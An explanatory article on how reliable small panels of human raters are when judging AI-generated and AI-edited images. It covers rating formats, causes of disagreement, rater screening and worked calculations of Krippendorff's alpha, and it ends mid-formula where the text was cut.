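# How reliable small panels of human raters are when judging AI-generated and AI-edited images

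## What raters are asked and why they disagree

An image generator makes a picture from a written description, and an image editor changes an existing picture to follow a written instruction. Software can measure some properties of the result, but whether an edit did what the user wanted and looks right is still largely a matter of human judgement. To compare models, researchers therefore show each output to a few people, often only three to five, combine their answers and rank the models. Many also publish a coefficient of agreement, commonly Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The coefficient is often between about 0.4 and 0.6, which is conventionally called "moderate agreement". The reliability of the ranking depends on what the raters were asked and why they disagreed.

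Suppose a photograph shows a station clock at noon, and the instruction is "change the time to half past three". Model A sets both hands correctly but also alters the brickwork behind the clock. Model B leaves the wall alone and sets the minute hand correctly, but points the hour hand straight at the three instead of midway between three and four. Three people see the original photograph with both edits and choose the better edit. Two choose A and one chooses B.

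This invented example shows a real difficulty. *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hard edits, gives clocks their own category, partly because the hour hand has to reflect the position of the minute hand. The pair of edits is one item, meaning one thing to judge, and the three people are its panel. A full study has many items, draws their panels from a larger rater pool, and would count this item as a win for model A.

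### Answer formats and criteria

The clock panel gave a pairwise preference, a choice between two outputs shown side by side. Some studies also allow ties. In *I2I-Bench*, a benchmark for editing models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) let raters answer A, B or tie and counted a tie as half a win. The format is easy for raters, but it records only which output won. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* that an image can win because it is good or because its competitor is weak.

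A rating is a score for one output on an ordered scale. Agrawal and colleagues used five steps, from "Not at all" to "Completely"; *EditReward* (2025) used four. Unlike a preference, ratings can show that both edits failed. But people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Two such raters could rank every image in the same order and still seldom give the same score. The shortest scale is a yes/no question. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for images made from several reference pictures, uses a checklist of these questions to judge each output.

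In a ranking, the rater puts several outputs in order. For *Training-Free Multi-Concept Image Editing* (2026), three experts ranked the results of four methods. One ranking of four images contains six pairwise preferences, but these provide less evidence than six independent answers because they come from a single sitting with the same images.

Whatever the format, the raters need a criterion, and editing studies mostly use three:

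- **Instruction following:** whether the model made the requested change, and made all of it.
- **Preservation:** whether it left the rest of the picture alone. Some papers call this consistency.
- **Visual quality:** whether the result is free of blur, seams and implausible shadows, and pleasant to look at.

Raters judge different criteria in different studies. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers only prompt following and consistency. Text-to-image studies have no source picture to preserve, so their raters usually judge how well the image matches the prompt and how good it looks.

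A model can do much better on one criterion than on another. Agrawal and colleagues counted an edit as a success on a criterion when the scores from its five raters averaged at least 4.5 out of 5. By that standard, GPT Image 1.5 succeeded on instruction following in 42.0% of edits and on preservation in 9.6%.

The clock panel's only criterion was "better". All three people might have chosen A if the researchers had asked only about the clock hands, or B if they had asked only about the wall. To keep raters from mixing criteria, Wang and colleagues tell them to judge one named dimension and ignore everything else. For example, a rater judging whether a subject kept its identity should pick the edit that kept it better, even if that edit has visible flaws.

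### Four sources of disagreement

Researchers on text annotation have classified the causes of disagreement. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which covers toxic comments, separates differences between raters, problems with the item, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) groups the causes into data, task and annotator factors. For someone running an image study, it is more useful to group the causes by how to deal with them: carelessness, unclear instructions, nearly equal outputs, and taste. Any of these could explain the lone vote for model B.

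Carelessness includes both clicking without looking and honest slips. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If slips are in random directions, they cancel out as the panel grows, so adding raters solves the problem.

Raters' errors can also lean in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a bias that most raters share. Otani and colleagues had differently screened groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate the realism of generated images and real photographs. The most lightly screened group took a median of 12 seconds per task and reached an alpha of 0.11, while workers with the platform's "Master" status took 25 seconds and reached 0.53. The hurried group also rated the generated images much higher on average (3.81 against 2.65), but the two groups differed little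 on the real photographs (4.78 against 4.58). The measured gap between real and generated images was therefore 0.97 points in the hurried group, compared with 1.93 among the Masters. Recruiting more hurried raters would have made their estimate of the gap more precise without correcting it. Screening helps, and slowing raters down may help too. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) hid the answer buttons from its raters until a short delay had passed.

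Unclear instructions leave raters answering different questions. If two members of the clock panel thought only the clock mattered and the third thought the wall counted too, expanding the panel to thirty would only show roughly how many people read the question each way. Clearer wording reduces this kind of disagreement. When Otani and colleagues replaced generic questions and labels with specific ones, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for the match with the prompt. Part of the rise for realism may have come from asking a different question, since the old question was about general quality and the new one was about whether the image looked AI-generated or real.

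The edit instruction can also be vague. Ventura, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) discuss the request to "make the dog look like it just returned from a long rainy trip" in *Editor's Choice*. Wet fur, a bathtub and an umbrella are all valid answers. Researchers can write guidelines that accept any sensible reading, but these don't settle whether raters should prefer a wet dog or a dog with an umbrella.

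Sometimes the outputs are about equally good. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) collected three judgements on each pair of image sets. It examined some of the prompts on which the three raters did not agree at all and found that both models had produced relevant images. Raters can also agree consistently that a pair is tied. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two annotators independently judged 350 pairs and agreed on 247. Of those agreements, 121 were ties, on pairs that automatic judges also scored as close. If the form has no tie option, choices on such pairs become close to random. More raters can confirm that a pair is close or reveal a small difference, but they cannot make the difference larger.

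Differences in taste are the source of disagreement that adding raters will not reduce at all. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, modelled how about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. For artworks, preferences varied continuously from abstract to figurative, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population as a whole, so the average misrepresents which kind of art they prefer. Higashi detected no such reversal for faces, and the opposing group was much smaller when a different sample judged the same artworks, so the figure depends on who takes part.

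Ratings of generated images also reflect personal taste. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of some 5,000 images, with 15 raters per image. They then trained a model to predict how much a particular person would like an image, using the image, the person's background and a few of their earlier ratings. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with individuals' scores, compared with 0.40 for the best general-purpose scorer. This modest advantage was smaller for average scores (0.53 compared with 0.51), which suggests that some of the apparently random disagreement between raters reflects stable preferences.

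In an editing study, taste mainly affects raters' judgments of visual quality, such as whether the new brickwork looks nicer. It has little effect on judgments of whether the hour hand is in the right place. A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the rater pool's average taste and of how divided the pool is.

It is hard to say how much each source of disagreement contributes when people rate images. For text, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined conflicting choices between chatbot answers and found that over 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. It attributes most of the conflicts to individual preference rather than annotator error. The shares may well differ for edited photographs, but the result is a reason not to treat every minority vote as a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*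 (2025) recommends that researchers remove disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which it calls noise, and record and analyse disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and experience, which it calls signal.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely another panel from the same pool would match the first panel's answers about the same items. Validity is how well the question measures what the study claims to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. For example, a large enough crowd of the hurried Mechanical Turk workers would return nearly the same averages every time, but those averages would still understate the gap between real and generated images.

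Agrawal and colleagues put two questions to human raters. In the rating study, an edit succeeded overall if it averaged at least 4.5 on all three criteria. Seedream 5.0 Lite managed this for 16.7% of edits and GPT Image 1.5 for 5.7%. In a separate study, three raters per pair said which output they preferred, and Seedream dropped to last place. On the hand-written instructions, its Elo score, a strength estimate computed from wins and losses as in chess, was 941 against 971 for GPT Image 1.5, each with a margin of 7. On the automatically written instructions, the two were level at 967 and 969. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an overall preference differs from a judgement by criteria, and a relative judgement from an absolute one. If so, both results could be reliable, and adding raters would not reconcile them. The ratings by criteria are more relevant to someone choosing an editor for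 product photographs, where the background must not change.

Online platforms have made it easy to add a hasty "which image is better, A or B?" survey to a paper. Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* that such surveys yield uninformative and potentially misleading conclusions.

Percent agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer to the same item. It is not enough to measure reliability because it is high whenever one answer is common. Two people who each say "yes" to a random 90% of images, without looking at any, will agree on about 82% of them. Alpha and similar coefficients therefore compare the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance from the same mix of answers.

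### What published studies report

For years, most papers did not report enough for readers to judge how reliable their human ratings were. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, mostly from the main computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Twenty included a human evaluation. Of these, 18 reported the number of samples judged, 11 the number of raters and only four the number of ratings per sample. None reported how well the raters agreed. Many used fewer than 100 samples per model. Raters chose the best output in ten papers, ranked the outputs in nine and gave numerical scores in three.

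Neighbouring fields had similar gaps. *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer* (2024), a review of methods that repaint a picture in another style, found studies with 10 to 220 participants and some that gave only the number of votes. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) found that, of 94 image-captioning papers with human evaluation, 19 reported statistical significance and six reported agreement between raters.

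The most thorough recent count, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers text rather than images. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from the 2024 and 2025 language-processing conferences that used people to judge long generated texts. The median study had three annotators and 170 samples. Of the papers, 46% reported agreement figures, 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none calculated the sample size needed. Mei and colleagues also warn that a low agreement score can reflect a subjective task or badly written instructions, and that readers can't tell which from the score alone.

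Image papers from 2025 and 2026 commonly describe the panel and the criteria. *Making Implicit Preservation Intent Explicit in Conversational Image Editing* (2026) is typical. It tested eight models on 40 editing scenarios, had three raters score each of the 320 outputs, and averaged the three scores on each criterion. Some papers also describe the raters' working conditions. The 22 annotators for *ImagenWorld* (2026), mostly graduate students, spent 30 to 90 seconds on each annotation and were limited to 200 a week to reduce fatigue.

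Studies now report agreement in various ways. Besides the studies already described, the table includes *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether generated images are consistent with facts about the world, and *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), which tests a training method for image generators.

| Study | Raters per item | Answer format | Published agreement |
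|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | 5 | Rating, 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.58, averaged over models and criteria |
| *KnowVis* | 3 | Rating, 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.72; 57% of ratings unanimous |
| *MDMR-Bench* | 5 | Yes/no checklist | Alpha 0.88 |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | 3 | Pairwise preference with ties | 83.8% agreement without ties; Fleiss' kappa 0.49 with ties |
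| *Training-Free Multi-Concept Image Editing* | 3 | Ranking of four methods | Kendall's W 0.68 |

Fleiss' kappa is another chance-corrected coefficient, and Kendall's W measures how similar several rankings are, so the figures in the last column can't be used to rank the studies. Even within one study, the figures can differ widely. The 83.8% and the 0.49 in the fourth row come from the same three annotators, but the percentage leaves out every pair that either rater called a tie and doesn't correct for chance.

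Some papers still give only a raw percentage of agreement. In the seed-pruning study, raters answered yes/no questions, and all of them gave the same answer on 80.3% of images. Three people who each said "yes" to a random 93% of images would agree about as often, so the figure means little without the overall share of "yes" answers.

The coefficient also depends on when researchers compute it. *KnowVis* reports alpha for the initial independent ratings, before any review of discrepancies. Agrawal and colleagues first removed raters whose scores correlated poorly, which eliminated 10 to 17% of the ratings. Such filtering tends to raise agreement among the remaining raters.

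## Designing the rating task

How well raters agree depends heavily on what researchers ask, what format they use, whom they ask, and whether they let raters talk to each other. Some of these choices improve the ratings, while others only raise the agreement coefficient.

### The criterion

Raters agree more about whether an edit did what it was supposed to do than about how good it looks. Ventura and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge how six models carried out 60 abstract instructions, such as "rainy trip". Three workers from a pool of eight scored each edit. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between two scores, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Kappa was 0.61 for preservation, 0.54 for instruction following and 0.28 for image quality. The overall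 figure of 0.47 doesn't show how much weaker agreement was on image quality, which is a good reason to report agreement separately for each criterion.

*EditReward* found a gap in the same direction with trained experts and a four-point scale. Ordinal alpha, which weights disagreements by distance in rank, was 0.668 for instruction following and 0.597 for visual quality. Only one expert scored each image in most of that dataset, so these figures can describe only images that several experts scored. In the benchmark portion, where three experts scored every image, alpha was 0.662 for instruction following and 0.611 for visual quality. The two studies used different raters, scales, images and coefficients, so it makes sense to compare criteria within each study but not to compare 0.28 with 0.597.

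A likely explanation is that the evidence for preservation and instruction following is on the screen. A rater can compare the source photograph with the edit and see whether the brickwork changed. The images don't show how much a slightly wrong shadow should lower the score, so raters rely on their own standards and taste. *EditReward* defines visual quality as physical plausibility, freedom from artefacts and aesthetic appeal, and raters have to weigh the three for themselves.

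Part of the gap may come from how similar the edits were, rather than from differences in taste. Chance-corrected agreement coefficients fall when the items are much alike, because there is less difference for raters to agree about. Ventura and colleagues showed people edits from only the six best-performing models, and these may have varied less in polish than in content.

Raters sometimes agree more on instruction following than on preservation. In *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), four experts independently ranked edits made from more ordinary instructions. Their rankings matched 90.3% of the time for instruction following, 82.9% for preservation and 79.1% for overall quality. An explicit instruction makes it fairly clear what to look for, whereas a small change in the background is easy to miss. Agreement was still lowest for overall quality, the vaguest of the three criteria.

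The wording of the scale can also decide which model wins. ImagenHub, a project that standardises comparisons of image models, publishes a lookup table for scoring edits in its *Human Evaluation*. An edit scores 0 if it ignores the instruction or completely changes the background, 1 if it mostly follows the instruction with minimal other changes, and 0.5 in between. Both clock edits from the earlier example would get 0.5, model A because of the wall and model B because of the hour hand. *EditReward* puts unrequested changes under instruction following. Its second-lowest score covers edits that noticeably alter other areas, and the next score up covers edits that achieve the main goal but miss a small detail, so model B would probably win. The two studies would report different results even if raters agreed perfectly under each rubric.

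Agrawal and colleagues asked raters to judge the two criteria separately and to report whether the instruction was faulty or impossible to carry out. For 26 of 1,315 instructions, a single annotator said it was. This option is worth copying because without it, a rater who spots a bad instruction can only report the problem by giving the model a low score.

### Ratings or comparisons

Pairwise preferences remove one source of disagreement, because raters don't have to share a scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* measured how much this helps. Its 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 50 paintings per genre from 1 to 5 on five aspects. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings and chose A, B or a tie for each aspect.

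The comparisons produced more consistent rankings than the ratings did. The correlation between an individual expert's ranking and the panel's consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The experts' uneven use of the scale, described earlier, probably explains some of the difference, because a rater who gives most paintings a 1 or a 5 leaves many of them tied.

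The comparisons also contained far more information. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs per expert but received only one rating per aspect, so random slips were more likely to cancel out in the comparisons. Converting the ratings into implied winners on the same 612 pairs gives a fairer test. Alpha was then 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.309 for the converted ratings, a modest advantage for the comparisons. The comparisons took 108 expert-hours and the ratings took seven. Experts could have made roughly 15 times as many ratings in those 108 hours, but the experiment did not test whether the extra ratings would have produced a better ranking.

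Other evidence on the two formats is mixed. In a small experiment with eight raters, Minni, Zhang and colleagues found in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) that people were faster and agreed more when comparing how well captions matched images than when rating the match. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) found less agreement on side-by-side choices when it compared four image generators on how well they followed their prompts. Alpha for those choices was below 0.5 in six of 12 model comparisons. For the three formats in which raters judged one image at a time, it was above 0.5 in 23 of 24 cases.

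These results are compatible. Images are easy to compare when they differ a lot, but two capable models given the same prompt often produce similar ones. The most reliable single-image formats in the *Gecko* study also broke the prompt into words or short questions, which gave raters something specific to check. The choice of format also affected individual verdicts. The single-image formats predicted the side-by-side winner only about 70% of the time.

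In an editing study, comparisons work well for questions of taste, such as which result looks more natural. They don't show whether an edit is good enough to use, so ratings or checklists are better for that question.

#### Ties

Raters vary widely in how often they choose a tie. In the painting study, the share of ties ranged from 0% for one expert to 25.7% for another, and experts who used more ties agreed less with the consensus. The form should therefore define a tie, for example as "I would be equally happy to receive either edit".

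A tie on an overall question can also hide a trade-off. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), comparison tasks commonly ask people to choose between images based on consistency and quality together. A rater might call the clock edits tied because one has better hands and the other a better wall. *EditReward* looks for such cases in its scores, where one edit leads on instruction following and the other on visual quality. It then uses each case as two opposite preferences when training its automatic judge. In a study with human raters, asking about each criterion separately is simpler.

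#### Left and right

Raters may favour the image on one side, whatever it shows. The available measurements come from automatic judges. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested five of them on 729 pairs of images with known human preferences. Depending on the judge, the preferred image won 7 to 43 percentage points more often when it came first. For judges of text, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found an average advantage of 8.6 points for the first position, more than the typical difference between the systems being compared. People may be less biased, but randomising the order is easy. *Generation Navigator* (2026), a study of an image-generation agent, did so for its human raters.

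How researchers randomise the order affects alpha as well as the win rate. Suppose two models are equally good and every rater picks the left-hand image 70% of the time:

- If model A is always on the left, it wins 70% of the votes.
- If the sides vary from pair to pair but the whole panel sees the same arrangement, each model wins half the votes. But two raters agree on 58% of pairs instead of 50%, and alpha is about 0.16 even though there is no difference in quality to detect.
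- If the software draws a new order for each rater and pair, the win rate is 50% and alpha is about zero, and both are correct.

The third arrangement is the one to use. Recording which side each output was on also makes it possible to measure the bias afterwards.

### Matching the question to the skill

A five-point scale can record that something is wrong with an image, but not what or where. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters agree more when the answer format suits the skill they are judging. Six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged images that three generators had made from 30 prompts per skill. All six used every format, so differences between formats do not come from using different raters.

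The annotators rated visual artefacts, such as a malformed hand, either by giving a score from 1 to 5 or by painting over the faulty areas, in which case the share of painted pixels became the score. They judged lettering either as a whole or word by word, marking each word right or wrong and using the spaces between words to mark unwanted additions. They judged landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products with or without three reference pictures.

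| Skill | Answer format | Alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual artefacts | Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27 to 0.50) |
| Visual artefacts | Brush | 0.82 (0.56 to 0.89) |
| Lettering | Yes/no | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.75) |
| Lettering | Rating | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.86) |
| Lettering | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79 to 0.94) |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Yes/no/unsure | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.68) |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Yes/no/unsure, with references | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.66) |
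| Landmarks, styles, names | Similarity rating, with references | 0.64 (0.54 to 0.72) |

The reference pictures made the biggest practical difference. Annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time without them and 2.5% of the time with them. Most of the uncertainty came from not knowing what the landmark or style should look like. Alpha also rose, but that increase is less certain because the intervals overlap.

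The result for the brush needs more caution. Eldesokey and colleagues call a disagreement extreme when the highest and lowest scores for an image differ by at least 40% of the scale, and the share of such images fell from 62.2% with ratings to zero with the brush. But by that rule, two people using the brush would have to differ by 40% of the picture's area, which is unlikely when most flaws are small. The score also doesn't depend on where people paint, so two people who mark different flaws of the same size count as agreeing perfectly. In a later comparison of four generators, brush scores barely differed between models, ranging from 0.995 to 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1. The brush is a good way to locate flaws, but a ruined face may cover few pixels and still make a picture useless, so researchers should also ask raters how serious the flaws are.

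Breaking a judgement into parts does not always help. Ventura and colleagues also asked their workers whether each person or object in the scene had changed, or stayed the same, as it should. Workers agreed less on these detailed answers (kappa 0.41) than on the overall instruction-following score (0.54). Checklists work best when all raters check the same items, such as the words on a sign, each of which is right or wrong. An abstract instruction does not supply a fixed list, and workers could add entries of their own.

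Eldesokey and colleagues studied generated images, but their formats could be adapted for edited ones. Raters could paint over every unrequested change to the station wall. A small drawing of a clock showing half past three would help raters who don't remember where the hour hand belongs.

To find out how many annotators are needed for a stable result, the researchers also repeatedly drew smaller groups from the six, recalculated alpha, and checked how much it varied with who was in the group. With the better-suited formats, the estimate changed little once groups reached four to five annotators, but this doesn't mean that individual raters became more reliable. Some of the stability comes from the method, because any two groups of five drawn from six people share at least four members. Comparing formats at the same group size is more informative, and the brush and word-by-word results varied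 less than the ratings did.

Small panels also ranked the models much as the full panel did. With four annotators, the average rank correlation with the full panel's scores was above 0.8 for every skill. Because there were only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of exactly 0.8, so a small panel may still occasionally swap two models with close scores. The number of raters a study should pay for also depends on the number of images.

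### Screening raters

Training should come before screening, because a rater who misunderstood the task may only need a better explanation. *EditReward* refined its guidelines in pilot studies, trained annotators on reference examples, and checked random samples throughout the main work. Ventura and colleagues gave workers illustrated guidelines with solved examples.

Qualification tests are common on crowdsourcing platforms. Ventura and colleagues admitted only fluent English speakers who passed one, and *EditInspector* (2025), a benchmark of edited images, used a paid test to choose its Mechanical Turk workers. The questions should have defensible right answers, such as whether the hour hand is in the correct position, because questions like which sky is prettier select people who share the researchers' taste.

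To catch raters who stop paying attention during the study, researchers can mix in items with a known answer, called attention checks. For example, an unchanged source photograph presented as an edit should get the lowest score for instruction following.

A rating task can also check whether each rater is consistent. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* showed each expert 30 pairs a second time, and the experts repeated their earlier answers 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. It also looked for circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These made up 0.10% to 4.47% of triples, whereas random choices without ties would produce 25%. The researchers reviewed the experts who differed most from the consensus and kept all of them.

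An expert who answers consistently but differently from the rest may have a minority taste, or may have noticed something the others missed. Removing people because they disagree with the others automatically raises alpha.

Suppose five people compare pairs of edits and, overall, choose each model equally often. Any two of the first four raters agree on 75% of comparisons, and the fifth agrees with each of them on 60%. Of the ten pairs of raters, six agree 75% of the time and four agree 60% of the time, so average agreement is 69%. With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50%, so alpha is about 1 − 0.31/0.50 = 0.38. Without the fifth rater, agreement is 75% and alpha is about 0.50.

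Low agreement doesn't show whether the fifth rater was clicking at random or was the only one who noticed the altered brickwork. Dropping the rater with the lowest average agreement never lowers the panel's average agreement, and alpha rises with it unless the mix of answers changes much. Even among five equally careful raters, someone will have the lowest agreement by chance.

To find out whether a filter has improved the data, researchers need to test it on judgements that were not used in the filtering. *Gecko* did this with a filter on prompts instead of raters. It kept the prompts on which people had agreed well when judging single images, then recalculated alpha for the side-by-side choices, which it had not used in the selection. Average alpha rose only from 0.45 to 0.47 on one set of prompts and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the other. The filter also risked removing prompts that were difficult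 but meaningful. Researchers can test a rater filter in a similar way by using half the items to decide whom to exclude and calculating alpha on the other half.

It is better to set exclusion rules before collecting data and to base them on qualification tests, attention checks, repeated items and response times. The paper should report how many people and ratings were excluded, the reason for each exclusion, and both alpha and the model ranking with and without the excluded ratings. If alpha rises sharply but the ranking stays the same, the filter made little difference to the conclusion. If the ranking changes, readers need to know whose opinions were removed. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which trains an automatic judge of edits, reports some of this information. Four of its five annotators passed both the initial calibration and the later quality checks, and the researchers excluded the fifth's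 scores from the final calculation.

Even with good screening, an agreement figure is hard to interpret if it isn't clearly defined. *EditInspector* reports average agreement of 80% to 86%, with all three workers giving the same answer on 42% to 57% of edits. These figures are consistent if "agreement" means the average share of a panel that chose its most common answer. Pairs of raters would then agree only about 60% to 70% of the time. The paper compares its accuracy figure with a chance level of 25%, because the question had four options. But one label accounted for 77% of edits, and two people answering at random in the same proportions as the final labels would agree about 60% of the time.

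### Independent judgements

Most studies have raters work alone. For their benchmark, Luo and colleagues had two experts look at five edits of the same picture together, discuss them, and agree on one ranking, with ties allowed.

They tested this method by giving the same samples to four experts working alone and eight working in pairs. On preservation, the individuals' rankings matched 82.9% of the time, and the pairs' rankings matched 95.0% of the time. The rate rose from 79.1% to 90.3% for overall quality, but only from 90.3% to 93.3% for instruction following. Luo and colleagues suggest that discussion helps most with small distortions and background changes, which one person can easily overlook. If one expert notices that a row of bricks has moved, the other can check.

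The gain is probably real, since different pairs reached their rankings separately. But the experiment does not show how much of it came from discussion and how much from adding a second rater. Two experts who worked alone and then combined their answers would be a fairer comparison. Luo and colleagues also report that, on average, each pair's rankings matched the majority of all pairs more than 97% of the time, though that majority included the pair's own answer.

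Because of these results, they had only one pair label each sample in the finished benchmark. Researchers cannot compute alpha on those labels, because alpha measures disagreement and each sample has only one answer. Entering the joint answer twice, once for each expert, would give an alpha of exactly 1, even if the judgements were poor. Researchers could treat each pair as a single rater and calculate alpha across the four pairs in the test, but the result would measure agreement between pairs who discuss their answers, not between individuals.

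Discussion also suits questions of fact better than questions of taste. It can correct a mistake about the position of the hour hand, but when raters disagree about taste, it may just replace two honest opinions with that of the more persuasive rater.

A study can get both independent ratings and the benefits of discussion if raters answer alone first. The researchers save those answers and calculate alpha from them. The panel then discusses the items it disagreed on, and the researchers store the agreed labels separately.

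## Computing Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares two amounts of disagreement. Observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average difference between two raters' answers about the same item. Expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average difference between any two answers in the study, whichever items they are about. The coefficient is:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Alpha is 1 when Dₒ is zero, and 0 when Dₒ equals Dₑ. It can be negative, either by chance in small samples or because some raters read the question the opposite way.

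Klaus Krippendorff devised the coefficient for content analysis, in which several people sort texts or pictures into categories. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) divides the calculation into four steps: arrange the answers in a table, count how often each pair of answers occurs together, choose a measure of distance between answers, and compare the observed distances with the expected ones.

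### A worked example with votes

Suppose three raters compare edits by models A and B for six source photographs. Each item is a pair of edits, and the raters' votes are as follows, recorded by model rather than by side of the screen:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| Rater 2 | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| Rater 3 | A | B | B | B | A | B |

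There are 11 votes for A and 7 for B. Three raters form three pairs per item, or 18 pairs in all. In 12 of these pairs, both raters gave the same answer, so percent agreement is 0.67.

The next step is to build a coincidence matrix, which counts how often each answer occurs alongside each other answer to the same item. For every item, list all ordered pairs of answers from different raters. Item 2 has the votes A, A and B, which make six ordered pairs: two of A with A, two of A with B, and two of B with A. Then multiply each pair by 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of raters who judged the item. Here the weight is 1/2, so item 2 adds 1 to each of three cells. Item 1, where all three voted for A, adds 3 to the A–A cell. The full matrix is:

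| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| **B** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | 11 | 7 | 18 |

Agreements are on the diagonal and disagreements are off it. The weight makes every vote count once, so the totals match the original 11 and 7 votes.

Observed disagreement is the off-diagonal share, 6/18 = 0.333. Expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 18 votes, drawn at random without replacement, differ, which is 2 × 11 × 7 / (18 × 17) = 0.503. Alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.503 = 0.34. The raters agreed on two thirds of comparisons, but random votes in the same proportions would have agreed on about half.

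Some of the terms cancel, which gives a shorter formula:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × Σ o(c,k) δ²(c,k) / Σ n(c) n(k) δ²(c,k)

Here n is the number of answers, n(c) is the number of those answers that are c, o(c,k) is the entry in the coincidence matrix for answers c and k, and δ²(c,k) is the squared distance between those answers. Both sums include each pair of different answers once. For votes, every mismatch has a distance of 1, so alpha in the example is 1 − 17 × 3/77 = 0.34.

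### Missing ratings

Image studies rarely have a complete table of ratings. If three people from a pool of 20 rate each image, 17 of the 20 cells for that image are empty. Alpha can still be calculated because it treats raters as interchangeable and compares only answers to the same item.

The number of answers can also vary between items. The weight of 1/(m − 1) makes each item contribute in proportion to its number of answers. An item with five answers has 20 ordered pairs, which the weight reduces to 5, and an item with three answers has 6, which it reduces to 3. An item with only one answer has no pairs, so it drops out of the calculation and must also be left out of n and n(c).

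*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, used alpha for this reason. Only 60% of its items reached the target of three raters. It recommends that future studies release items in batches, waiting until each batch has enough ratings before releasing the next.

*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) uses simulations to test how missing ratings affect alpha. The researchers deleted half of the ratings at random in three scenarios, and the average error in alpha stayed below 1%. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, so they discarded incomplete items before calculating it, and the result was about a quarter too low.

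These results apply only when ratings are missing at random. If raters skip the images they find hardest to judge, the remaining ratings will probably agree more than the full set would have. A study should therefore report how many ratings are missing, and whether some models or types of edit have more missing ratings than others.

### A worked example with ratings

On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5. Suppose three raters score five edits for instruction following:

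| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Edit 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Edit 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Edit 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Edit 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The raters are never unanimous, but their scores for each edit are within one point of each other. They clearly agree that edits 1 and 5 are good and edit 4 is bad.

The ratings are two 1s, three 2s, two 3s, four 4s and four 5s. Each edit adds 1 to a diagonal cell of the coincidence matrix and 1 to each of two mirror-image cells off the diagonal. Counting each mirror-image pair once, the off-diagonal entries are one for 1 and 2, one for 2 and 3, one for 3 and 4, and two for 4 and 5.

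The versions of alpha differ only in how they define distance:

- **Nominal alpha** gives every mismatch a distance of 1.
- **Interval alpha** uses the numerical difference, so 4 and 5 are 1 apart and 1 and 5 are 4 apart.
- **Ordinal alpha** uses the difference in rank. It counts the ratings between the two scores, plus half of the ratings at each of the two scores.

As a formula, the rank distance is:

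δ(c,k) = n(c) + … + n(k) − (n(c) + n(k)) / 2

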